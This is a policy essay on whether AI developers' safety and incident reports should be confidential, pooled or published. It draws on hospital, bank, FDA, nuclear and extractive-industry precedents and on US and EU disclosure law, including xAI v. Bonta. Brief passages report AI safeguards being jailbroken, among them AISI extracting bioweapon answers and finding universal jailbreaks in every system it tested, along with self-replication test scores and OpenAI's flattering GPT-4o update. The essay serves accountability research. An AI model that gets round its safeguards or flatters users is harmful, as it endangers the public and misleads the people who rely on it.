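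In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Among those, 80 percent said its feedback had helped prevent further errors. This is encouraging, but the hospitals were judging a service they had chosen. Little in this system replaces public pressure, because a patient safety organisation can't make a hospital follow its advice.

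A law Minnesota passed in 2003 requires hospitals to report a fixed list of serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. The state publishes how many events of each type each named hospital reported, but keeps the hospital's detailed analysis of the causes confidential. The first report, in 2005, counted 99 events, and the annual total had reached about 600 by 2023. The state widened its definitions over that period, so the figures can't show whether care got worse, but they do show that hospitals kept reporting under their own names when the law required it.

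Fear of exposure may not be the main reason people stay silent. In 2012 the same inspector general found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 percent of cases of patient harm, even though the reports went to their hospitals' internal systems, where no outsider would see them. Staff hadn't thought they needed to report most of the others. An AI developer's engineers could easily have the same difficulty knowing whether to report a model that behaves oddly in a test, so a clear definition of an incident might produce more reports than a promise of secrecy.

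### Banks keep their ratings secret but not their stress tests

US bank examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5, and the bank may not disclose its rating. Secrecy encourages bankers to speak openly with examiners, and it avoids frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. Instead of relying on public pressure, supervisors can use legal powers that INPO and NASA lack to stop a bank from expanding, fine it or remove its managers.

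These powers don't help if supervisors wait too long to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this after the failure, from the Federal Reserve's own review. As in Washington, the authority had been told about many of the problems but didn't make anyone fix them in time.

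The Federal Reserve does publish the results of its stress tests under each bank's name. These tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. The first, in May 2009, covered 19 large banks and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital between them. Publication does little to make banks less candid here because they must supply the data in a standard form, and the Federal Reserve runs the calculations. It would be much more likely to make a worried risk manager less open in conversation with an examiner.

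In *Observing Enforcement* (2022), Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy studied a 1989 law that made US regulators publish their formal orders against banks. Publication led regulators to issue more orders and intervene sooner, but it also made the orders less informative, as the candour argument predicts, because they contained more boilerplate. Regulators wrote these orders, however, and a company writing about itself might react differently.

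### The device reports that doctors couldn't see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has kept some safety reports confidential without needing to. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA about injuries and malfunctions, and it normally puts their reports in a public database. From the late 1990s, it let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead, to save paperwork. It left these summaries out of the database.

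In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had used this route to report at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database before choosing a stapler would have concluded that staplers rarely failed.

The FDA ended the programme within months and released more than five million old reports. In 2021 it also tightened its rules for staplers used inside the body. The FDA had held the information for years, so more reports or franker ones would have made little difference. The change was that surgeons and patients could now see them. Manufacturers had a legal duty to report either way, so the case is weak evidence about voluntary reporting, but AI developers have the same kind of duty for any report that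 the law already requires.

### Which AI reports need confidentiality to be candid

The argument is strongest for near-misses inside a company. If an engineer notices that a model briefly got around a safeguard and then fixes the gap, perhaps three people know about it. No inspector will find it later, so it will be reported only if one of them is willing to write the report. Protection from punishment and bad publicity could make that significantly more likely.

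A governance report contains very little of this kind. It covers who can stop a launch, which tests the company promises to run and whether an outside reviewer checked them. Managers and lawyers probably approve every sentence whether or not the report is published, and many employees know whether the answers are true. If a company says it could not answer such questions frankly in public, readers may reasonably wonder how its frank answers would differ from its public ones.

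Risk reports fall between these two. Test results resemble those of the banks' stress tests, especially when an external evaluator runs the tests, and publishing them should do little to reduce candour. Employees interviewed about their doubts are more likely to hold back if the interviews will be published. A company could give the full interviews to an evaluator and publish the evaluator's account of employees' worries, without names.

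The case for secrecy is much weaker once an incident has harmed people outside the company. Aviation's confidential reporting scheme excludes accidents, and the NTSB publishes its investigations of them. A company can also be candid in public about a failure that its users have already noticed. OpenAI, for example, admitted that it had launched its flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' misgivings.

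A company that asks for confidentiality to protect candour should therefore be able to say who will read the report and what that reader can do about it. The recipient needs staff who can investigate and the power to demand repairs, or at least a way to reach someone who has that power. The recipient should also publish how many reports it received, what kinds of problem they described and how many of those problems remain unrepaired. These totals would not identify any engineer, but they would let outsiders notice when the recipient has stopped acting on reports.

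## What the law lets governments publish or compel

Officials may have to release a report they promised to keep confidential if a journalist asks for it, and a court may block a law that orders companies to publish. Most of the law on these questions comes from cases about nuclear plants, pesticides, cigarettes and greenhouse gases. Lawyers are now arguing over how far it applies to AI, mainly in the United States, where most leading frontier developers are based.

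### Releasing what a company has filed

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must hand them over unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency got from someone else. Congress didn't define "confidential", so the courts defined it.

In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that information was confidential if releasing it would probably either make similar information harder for the government to get in future or substantially harm the competitive position of the company that provided it. A company that only feared embarrassment would have had trouble meeting this test.

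In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the same court made it much easier to keep voluntary reports secret. Critical Mass, a campaign group, had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety reports by INPO, the industry body that inspects nuclear plants in private. INPO had given the commission these reports voluntarily, on condition that it not pass them on without permission. The court ruled by seven votes to four that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't customarily release it to the public, even without proof that publication would cause harm.

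Critical Mass warned that agencies and companies could abuse this rule. An agency with the power to demand a report could accept it as a voluntary filing instead, and the public would lose access to it. The court answered that the act doesn't require agencies to use their powers in whatever way gives the public the most information.

In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The court ruled that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information without that assurance also qualifies.

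Fear of information requests is a weak reason for an AI developer to refuse to file a voluntary report with a federal agency. Suppose a developer gives an agency an unpublished account of a failed safeguard, and the agency promises in writing to keep it private. A journalist who requested the account would very probably not get it, even if it would be useless to a rival. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority, and the company could sue to stop an official who tried to release the account.

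An agency must still release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the confidential parts. Since 2016, it has been able to withhold the confidential parts only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York interpreted this as harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which brings back part of the harm test the Supreme Court had dropped.

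Protection also depends on whether the company normally keeps the information private. A developer that publishes incident counts in its system cards would struggle to argue that they are customarily private, so the rule gives the most protection to the companies that publish the least. An agency can reduce this problem by announcing before anyone files that it will publish the reports, as the OECD did with the Hiroshima questionnaire, because companies then have no assurance of privacy to rely on.

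These rules apply only to federal agencies. States have their own public records laws, and a legislature can exempt a whole class of reports in advance. California did this in SB 53, its frontier AI law, for the incident reports that developers must send to the state.

### Making a company give up a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. A trade secret is an unusual kind of property because publication destroys it, even though the company still has the information.

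The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental studies to EPA, and it had spent more than $23 million on them. A 1978 law let EPA disclose much of this data to the public. Monsanto argued that disclosure would take its property.

The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but held that whether publishing a study could be a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted it. From 1972 to 1978, the law let companies mark material as a trade secret and barred EPA from disclosing it. Monsanto relied on that explicit guarantee when it submitted studies in those years, so publishing them could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew that EPA could publish what it submitted, and it had to accept that condition if it wanted to sell its pesticides.

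Before 1972 the law neither guaranteed secrecy nor allowed publication. The court also found no taking for studies submitted in that period. It reasoned that pesticides had long been heavily regulated and a matter of great public concern, so Monsanto should have realised that the government might one day publish the data.

In the middle period, Monsanto had what the law calls a "reasonable investment-backed expectation". This means that the owner invested money in something believing the law would protect it, and that the law at the time gave good grounds for that belief. Courts weigh this expectation together with the economic damage to the owner and the purpose of the government's action.

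The Supreme Court left the pesticide law in force and told Monsanto to seek compensation in a claims court, although *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) says the Court struck down part of the law. A government that loses a similar case over AI may therefore still be able to publish if it is willing to pay.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in the companies' favour. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and planned to publish them where this could reduce health risks. Federal law required only lists that identified neither the company nor the brand. The federal appeals court in Boston ruled against Massachusetts. The state had never promised secrecy, but Hattingh explains that the court thought the companies could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their recipes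 secret.

Hattingh infers that the AI rules legislators write now will affect what they can require later. In 2025, bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois let developers redact their published safety frameworks where they considered it necessary to protect a trade secret. If a state has such a rule for years, a developer could say that it invested in a new testing method because it expected the method to stay secret. Hattingh therefore wants the laws to include a public-interest exception from the start.

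I find the inference plausible but uncertain. Monsanto won only on data it had submitted under an explicit guarantee, and an exemption from today's duty to publish isn't a promise that the duty won't expand. Hattingh's argument is closer to the tobacco ruling, which courts in California and New York don't have to follow. Frontier AI is also becoming the sort of industry the Supreme Court described in *Monsanto*, where public concern is so great that companies should expect new disclosure rules.

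Courts also disagree about when a state can make disclosure a condition of doing business there. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins, an ordinary product, as a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about disclosing the hazards of dangerous substances. A report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon seems more like the pesticide data in *Monsanto* than the raisins in *Horne*.

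A more recent ruling also helps states. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), drug companies challenged an Oregon price-reporting law that lets the state publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected their challenge to the law as a whole, but a company could still object to the release of a particular secret. Oregon's rule is similar to the exception Hattingh proposes for AI.

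### Compelling a company to speak

The First Amendment protects companies as well as people from having to say what the government wants. Courts use three tests for laws that compel speech, and the choice of test often decides the case.

Under *strict scrutiny*, the government must have a compelling reason for a law and must restrict speech as little as possible in pursuing it. Governments usually lose these cases. *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The government needs a substantial reason, and the law must directly serve that reason without going further than necessary.

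The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. When a law requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services, the requirement only has to be reasonably related to the government's aim and not unduly burdensome. Ohio's aim was to prevent deception, and several appeals courts have since accepted other aims, such as public health. The Supreme Court hasn't settled how far the test extends.

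Safety reports don't automatically qualify for the lenient test. A 2022 California law required large social media platforms to tell the state twice a year whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforced those rules. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny instead and ruled that this part of the law probably failed it. The court reasoned that making a company explain its policies in the state's own categories forced it to take a position on which controversial speech counts as hateful or extremist. California later settled and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

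The Ninth Circuit explained the line between fact and opinion much more fully on 9 November 2026, when it ruled on two California climate laws. Opponents argued that the laws would impose massive costs on business, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). SB 253 covers an estimated 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). It requires them to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, and later to add emissions from suppliers, customers and others. SB 261 requires companies to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

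The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and energy use. It treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts investors can use. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court compared the figures to product warnings and credited studies showing that such rules had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. It applied the intermediate test without deciding whether the lenient one was correct.

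The other requirements probably fail strict scrutiny. Companies would have to get figures on other firms' emissions from those firms or estimate them from industry averages. The court thought neither method was accurate enough and the results gave investors too little information. The climate-risk reports would require predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputations, and judgments about how climate change should affect a company's strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw these as subjective, value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject.

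The ruling determines only what California can enforce while the lawsuit continues. One of the three judges partly dissented. The lower court still has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain valid without the rule on other firms' emissions, and the whole law could be invalidated if it can't.

### Facts and opinions in an AI safety report

Nobody knows yet how courts will treat each part of an AI safety report. This table lists the parts in a rough order suggested by the climate ruling, starting with those that would be easiest for a government to require.

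| Part of a report | What kind of statement it is | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests the company ran, and the scores | Fact about its own model | A company's own emissions |
| Number of incidents under a fixed definition | Fact about its own operations | A company's own emissions |
| Whether it followed its safety framework | Mostly fact, if the promises are specific | A company's own emissions |
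| How customers or other developers might misuse the model | Estimate of other people's conduct | Suppliers' and customers' emissions |
| The chance that a model will cause a catastrophe | Prediction | Climate-risk reports |
| How much risk is acceptable | Value judgment | Climate-risk reports |

This order roughly matches the evidence from workplaces and mines, where publication improved safety when it gave readers specific, checkable facts. A government that kept to the first three rows would therefore lose less than it might seem, but it would still lose the company's reasoning about what the test results mean, which outside experts may most want to challenge.

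SB 53 goes beyond those three rows. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which are at least partly predictions. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary could complain that the law makes it discuss the subject on the state's terms. California could reply that the developer chooses its own methods under its own framework, and that mass casualties are a less controversial subject than hate speech, though people disagree strongly about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

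Unreleased models raise a different difficulty, because customers can't use test results to choose a model that isn't for sale. A state would probably have to argue instead that investors need the information. The climate ruling would help, because the court accepted that facts about a company's own operations can be commercial speech when they bear on investment.

A law that requires confidential filing may face an easier legal test than one that requires publication. In the *Stolfi* case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished laws that make companies report to the government from laws that make them address the public directly. But in the X case, the reports went to the state attorney general, and the court still ruled against the law.

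### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

*xAI v. Bonta* is the first major test of these doctrines on an AI disclosure law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, is challenging California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It lists 12 topics, including the data's sources and size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the company collected it. The law applies to models released since the start of 2022.

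AB 2013 concerns training data, not safety testing, and unlike SB 53 it has no exemption for trade secrets. It also does not specify how detailed the high-level summary it requires must be. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the law contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through a general law against unfair competition.

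xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short disclosure the next day. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a request to block the law while the case continued, it argued that developers spend heavily to find good data that their competitors aren't using. Publishing the details would let rivals copy or improve on xAI's work, and consumers would gain little because they care about how a model performs. xAI called this an uncompensated taking of its trade secrets. It also argued that the law compels speech, and that it is too vague for a company to know how much to disclose.

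California answers that the summaries state facts about a product. "That is classic commercial speech," it told the appeals court, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Swift (2026) reports in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* that xAI likens its data to Coca-Cola's secret formula, while the law's supporters say California is asking only for an ingredient label.

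Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal xAI's secrets. If xAI had invented a better way to filter its data, for example, it could disclose that it filters the data without explaining how. Hattingh also knows of no case in which a court accepted xAI's boldest argument, that forcing a company to disclose a trade secret is an outright seizure of property rather than a regulation that goes too far.

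xAI has better arguments about timing and readership. A company can leave a market to avoid a new condition, but it can't go back to 2022 and decide not to release a model. And Hattingh accepts that giving the details to a regulator might meet some of the public's need.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law on 4 March 2026. xAI's trade-secret argument failed because the company hadn't identified any trade secrets. In its complaint, xAI explained why datasets in general could be valuable secrets, but didn't claim that its own data was unique or that it cleaned the data in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer that wants to withhold part of a safety report on competitive grounds should also expect to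 have to name what a rival would gain from it.

xAI's speech claim was closer. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal found the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which model to use, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He didn't believe xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from them, but he had too little evidence to judge whether the law demanded more than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning. In response to xAI's argument that the law was vague, he pointed out that xAI had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

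xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argued that Bernal had left the law in force on the speculation that California might find better evidence later, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had by then posted their own summaries, which are fairly general. That could hurt xAI's case, as Sokhansanj points out, because if the state accepts summaries like these, xAI would have to explain why it can't write one without giving away its secrets.

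Supporters of other disclosure laws worry more about the Ninth Circuit's reasoning than about AB 2013 itself. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, strict scrutiny could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, including SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. Intermediate scrutiny would still give companies a stronger basis for suing and delaying new rules. The lenient test would leave legislatures the most room. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out a brief asking for a relaxed standard for laws that require accurate product information. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group supports California, told Transformer that he expects the courts to favour the state.

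The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, nine days after its climate ruling. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision as of 28 November. Developers must still post their summaries in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

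The climate ruling probably helps California, because three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit generally have to follow the court's earlier published decisions. Most of the 12 topics cover what data a company used and what it did with that data. Disclosing this is much more like reporting a company's own emissions than predicting climate risk. xAI could still win narrowly, for example if the judges think the law sets no limit on how much detail the state can demand. A ruling on that ground would do less damage to laws that state exactly what a company must report.

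### Access to documents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in the documents they obtain from developers, but people can ask for those documents under a 2001 regulation on access to EU records. An institution can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The American exemption has no such override. In *PTC Therapeutics v. European Medicines Agency* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice refused to presume that a drug company's entire clinical trial report was confidential. The company had to explain which passages would harm it if released, and how, and the agency could release the report with limited redactions. A developer that sends a safety report to the European Commission might have to give the same kind of explanation. But the court has accepted a general presumption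 of secrecy for files from merger and cartel investigations, so a report that the Commission obtained while investigating a developer could be harder to get.

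## Pooling companies' reports into an anonymous summary

A regulator that has promised companies confidentiality can still give the public some information by publishing a pooled summary of their reports. This is meant to keep companies as candid as they are in a confidential filing while showing the public whether the industry's problems are growing.

Suppose five developers report 50, 6, 3, 2 and 1 incidents in a year, and the pooled summary gives only the total, 62. The next year, the first developer cuts its incidents from 50 to 20, while the second's rise from 6 to 36. The total is still 62, so readers see a flat trend and can't credit the first developer or blame the second. If a sixth developer then joins and reports ten incidents, the total rises to 72 even though no developer has got worse.

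Customers and job applicants can't use a pooled summary to choose between companies, but it can still help a legislator decide whether the industry needs a new rule. Engineers can also use it to learn about a type of failure without finding out which company had it. The nuclear industry's private inspectors share warnings this way.

### Britain's trends report

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 frontier systems over two years. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that AISI shared the results mainly with government and the companies. In December 2025 it published a summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented as a way to strengthen transparency and public understanding. The summary combines AISI's own test results rather than companies' reports, but it raises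 the same problem as an anonymous summary of those reports because it doesn't label models or developers.

The trends are clear even without company names. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40 percent of the time. Between 2023 and 2025, success on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet rose from 5 to 60 percent. A minister deciding how urgently to act doesn't need to know which company built the model behind each result.

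The findings on safeguards lose much more when the systems aren't named. AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. On one leading system, an expert used a publicly known trick to get answers about biological weapons in ten minutes. On another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and a new method. Even among very recent releases, basic attacks worked on some systems, while others resisted for many hours. AISI says the difference usually depends on how much effort a company has put into its defences and which systems it chooses to protect best. Customers, investors and the companies' own staff could use that comparison, but they can't tell which system was which.

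AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The finding applies to every company in the sample, so readers lose nothing if the names are removed, but removing them doesn't protect any company either.

The AI Security Institute explains that it kept models anonymous in its trends report because it wanted to illustrate broad trends, not to compare developers. It does name models in other publications. In 2026 it published separate hacking results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as it had for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A reader with a list of launch dates can probably also guess some of the models in the trends report, because its charts plot results by release date.

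### Recovering a company's figure from the total

Government statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because they publish totals for industries in which one or two companies do most of the business. Linehan and Dineen's guidance for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, gives the example of a country with two uranium mining companies. If the office publishes the industry's revenue, each company can subtract its own and learn the other's.

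Statistical offices use three main rules to decide whether a total is safe to publish. The simplest is a *minimum number of contributors*, usually three. If only one company contributes, the total is that company's figure, and if two contribute, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Linehan and Dineen note that people often recommend a minimum of five for business statistics.

A *dominance rule* limits how much of a total can come from the largest contributors. According to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a survey of US agencies from about 2004, the Agriculture Department's economic research service wouldn't publish a total if one company accounted for 60 percent or more of it, unless that company gave written permission. Linehan and Dineen give a common version in which the two largest companies' combined share can't exceed 80 percent.

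The *p-percent rule* starts from what the best-placed rival could work out. This is normally the second-largest contributor, because it can subtract more from the total than anyone else except the largest company itself. Call the total T, the largest figure a and the second-largest b. The second company knows that a can't be more than T − b. The office treats the total as unsafe if this estimate is less than p percent too high, or

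T − a − b < (p/100) × a.

In the example of the five developers, the second company subtracts its own 6 incidents from the total of 62 and learns that no rival had more than 56. The largest had 50, so this estimate is only 12 percent too high. Under a 15 percent rule, the three smaller companies would need at least 7.5 incidents between them to hide the largest one's figure. They have 6, so the office couldn't publish even the total.

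| Rule | The five developers | Can the office publish 62? |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Five | Yes |
| Largest below 60 percent | 81 percent | No |
| Two largest at most 80 percent | 90 percent | No |
| p-percent rule, with p at 15 | The rest have 6 and need 7.5 | No |
| p-percent rule, with p at 10 | The rest have 6 and need 5 | Yes |

A limit on the largest company's share of a total may not keep that company's figure confidential. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Longhurst and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest companies have 50,000 and 49,000. Both are well below a 90 percent limit, but the second can estimate the first's figure to within 2 percent by subtracting its own from the total.

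Rivals may have information that the rules don't account for. If the second developer guesses that every company had at least one incident, it can subtract another three to get 53, which is within 6 percent of the truth. It can get closer if it knows that it ranks second and that the office uses a 10 percent rule. The total must have passed that rule to be published, so 56 is at least 10 percent more than the largest figure, which therefore can't exceed 50.9. Incidents come in whole numbers, so the largest figure is at most 50, which is the correct answer. This is why Hundepool and colleagues insist that offices keep the value of p secret, as the US Census Bureau does. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether an office applied a sensible rule.

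Breaking the total down by type of incident creates more ways to work out confidential figures. In one of the handbook's examples, an office hides the output of one part of an industry but publishes the total, 56,600, and the other two parts, 47,600 and 8,002. Anyone can subtract the two parts from the total to get the hidden figure, 998. To protect it, the office must also withhold either another part or the total. An incident summary that left out one sensitive category but gave the overall count and all the other categories would reveal the missing count in the same way.

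When only a few companies pool their reports, each one that publishes its own count also weakens the anonymity of those that don't. If the four smaller developers published their counts, which add up to 12, anyone could subtract that from the pooled total of 62 and learn that the largest developer's count was 50. The smaller developers have a motive to publish, because the pooled total makes all five look bad.

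Whether these rules allow a total to be published depends on how unevenly the incidents are spread across companies. Five developers with about 12 incidents each could publish their total under any of the rules. But AI companies probably differ greatly in how hard they look for incidents, and closer monitoring will find more of them. The company that reports the most may therefore be the most diligent. If it realises that rivals can work out its figure, it has a reason to report less next time. Hundepool and colleagues warn of this reaction in business surveys, where a company that loses trust may refuse to answer, or may give inaccurate figures if the survey is compulsory.

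An office can publish a range instead of a number, or combine several years. It can also ask the largest company for permission to publish the total. If the developer with 50 incidents agrees, the office needs to protect only the others, and the total of 62 easily passes the 15 percent rule. But a company willing to let rivals work out its figure has little reason not to publish the figure itself.

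### The antitrust guideline

Competition authorities also worry about pooled data, because companies that know each other's prices or plans can coordinate without ever meeting, which harms customers. In 1996 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said they would normally not challenge a survey of health care prices or wages if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. At least five providers also had to contribute to each published figure, none could account for more than 25 percent of it, and readers had to be unable to identify any provider's data. Lawyers in other industries came to treat these conditions as a rule of thumb.

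The five developers would meet the first threshold but badly fail the second, because one of them accounts for 81 percent of the incidents. Asking that company for permission wouldn't help here, because the rule was meant to protect customers.

The Justice Department withdrew the guideline in February 2023, and the commission followed in July. Doha Mekki, a Justice Department official, argued that modern data analysis and pricing software could make old or merged data valuable to competitors. Companies now have no fixed threshold to rely on, so their lawyers have to judge each exchange on its facts. A count of safety incidents is very different from a price list, so the legal risk of pooling it should be low. A pooled report on planned launch dates or computing power would be riskier, because companies could use it to decide when to compete.

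### METR's report on four companies

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, combined naming and anonymity when it assessed the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) names the four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and explains the terms on which they took part. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could use, and METR wrote one public report about all four.

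The companies could not veto that public report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish. This time it sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date and made only minor changes, to correct errors or add information.

The companies still had a good deal of control over the contents. Each could have METR remove a non-public fact about it, or present it without the company's name. METR mentioned such changes only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that several interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved material for publication. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth left after seeing its private report, which would skew the industry report toward companies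 that were happier with METR's findings.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It says it made such choices because it needed good working relationships, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A commenter on the post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

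With four named participants, removing a name doesn't hide much. An outsider who reads that "one developer" had a certain problem has a one in four chance of guessing which, and a participant that knows it wasn't responsible has a one in three chance. A detail about the company's software or staff could identify it. The arrangement gave the public an independent account of systems it can't see, which a confidential filing would not have done. But a company in the pilot could expect little public pressure to fix a weakness that only it had.

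### California's first annual summary

California law will soon require this kind of pooling. Under SB 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The office's entry in the state's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, includes a column for a link to each edition, so the public will probably be able to read the report.

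The office has to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The law doesn't set a minimum number of companies or limit any company's share of a total, so the office must decide what counts as anonymous. That will be hard if the numbers are small. If the report gives a total of one, every developer that reported nothing will know that a competitor had an incident. Descriptions may be more revealing than counts. A sentence about a hacking incident at a website that hosts AI models would point most informed readers to OpenAI and Hugging Face.

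An office that applied the statisticians' rules strictly could end up with almost nothing to publish. It would do better to focus on details that don't depend on names, such as which kinds of safeguard failed, how companies discovered the failures and how many remain unfixed. It could also ask the companies involved in well-known incidents for permission to describe those incidents.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page with the reporting portal, invites the public to report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose which public reports to review. A rise in the total from one year to the next could therefore mean that there were more incidents, that the public sent more reports, or that the office reviewed more of them.

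The same portal takes developers' regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are also confidential, and the annual report doesn't have to cover them, so the public may not see even a pooled version. But the office and the attorney general can send legislators individual incident reports after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. A pooled count can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not whether safety frameworks prevent them. To study that, a researcher would have to match each incident with the framework of the company that had it.

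### Oil and mining companies move to named reports

Oil, gas and mining companies have already been through a debate over whether their reports should be pooled or published under each company's name. They pay governments large sums in taxes, royalties and fees, and in some countries officials have stolen part of the money. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, announced the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) in 2002 to make such theft harder. Companies in a participating country report what they paid, the government reports what it received, and an independent administrator compares the two.

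At first each country could decide whether to publish the figures by company or only in total. Nigeria published them by company, while Azerbaijan's early reports combined the payments of the foreign companies working there. Combining payments can hide the discrepancies that the comparison is supposed to reveal. Suppose one company says it paid $100 million and the government recorded $90 million, while another says it paid $50 million and the government recorded $60 million. Both sides' totals are $150 million, so the pooled report shows no discrepancy.

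In May 2013 the EITI adopted a new standard that required every participating country to publish the figures by company, government agency and type of payment. It later required figures by project too, for financial years ending at the end of 2018 or later. Participation still grew, from about 40 countries in 2013 to more than 50 by 2019, although the United States withdrew in 2017, saying that its laws didn't fit the EITI's requirements. Governments decide whether to join the EITI, and companies then have to comply, so this growth is weak evidence of whether AI companies would stay in a voluntary scheme that began to name them.

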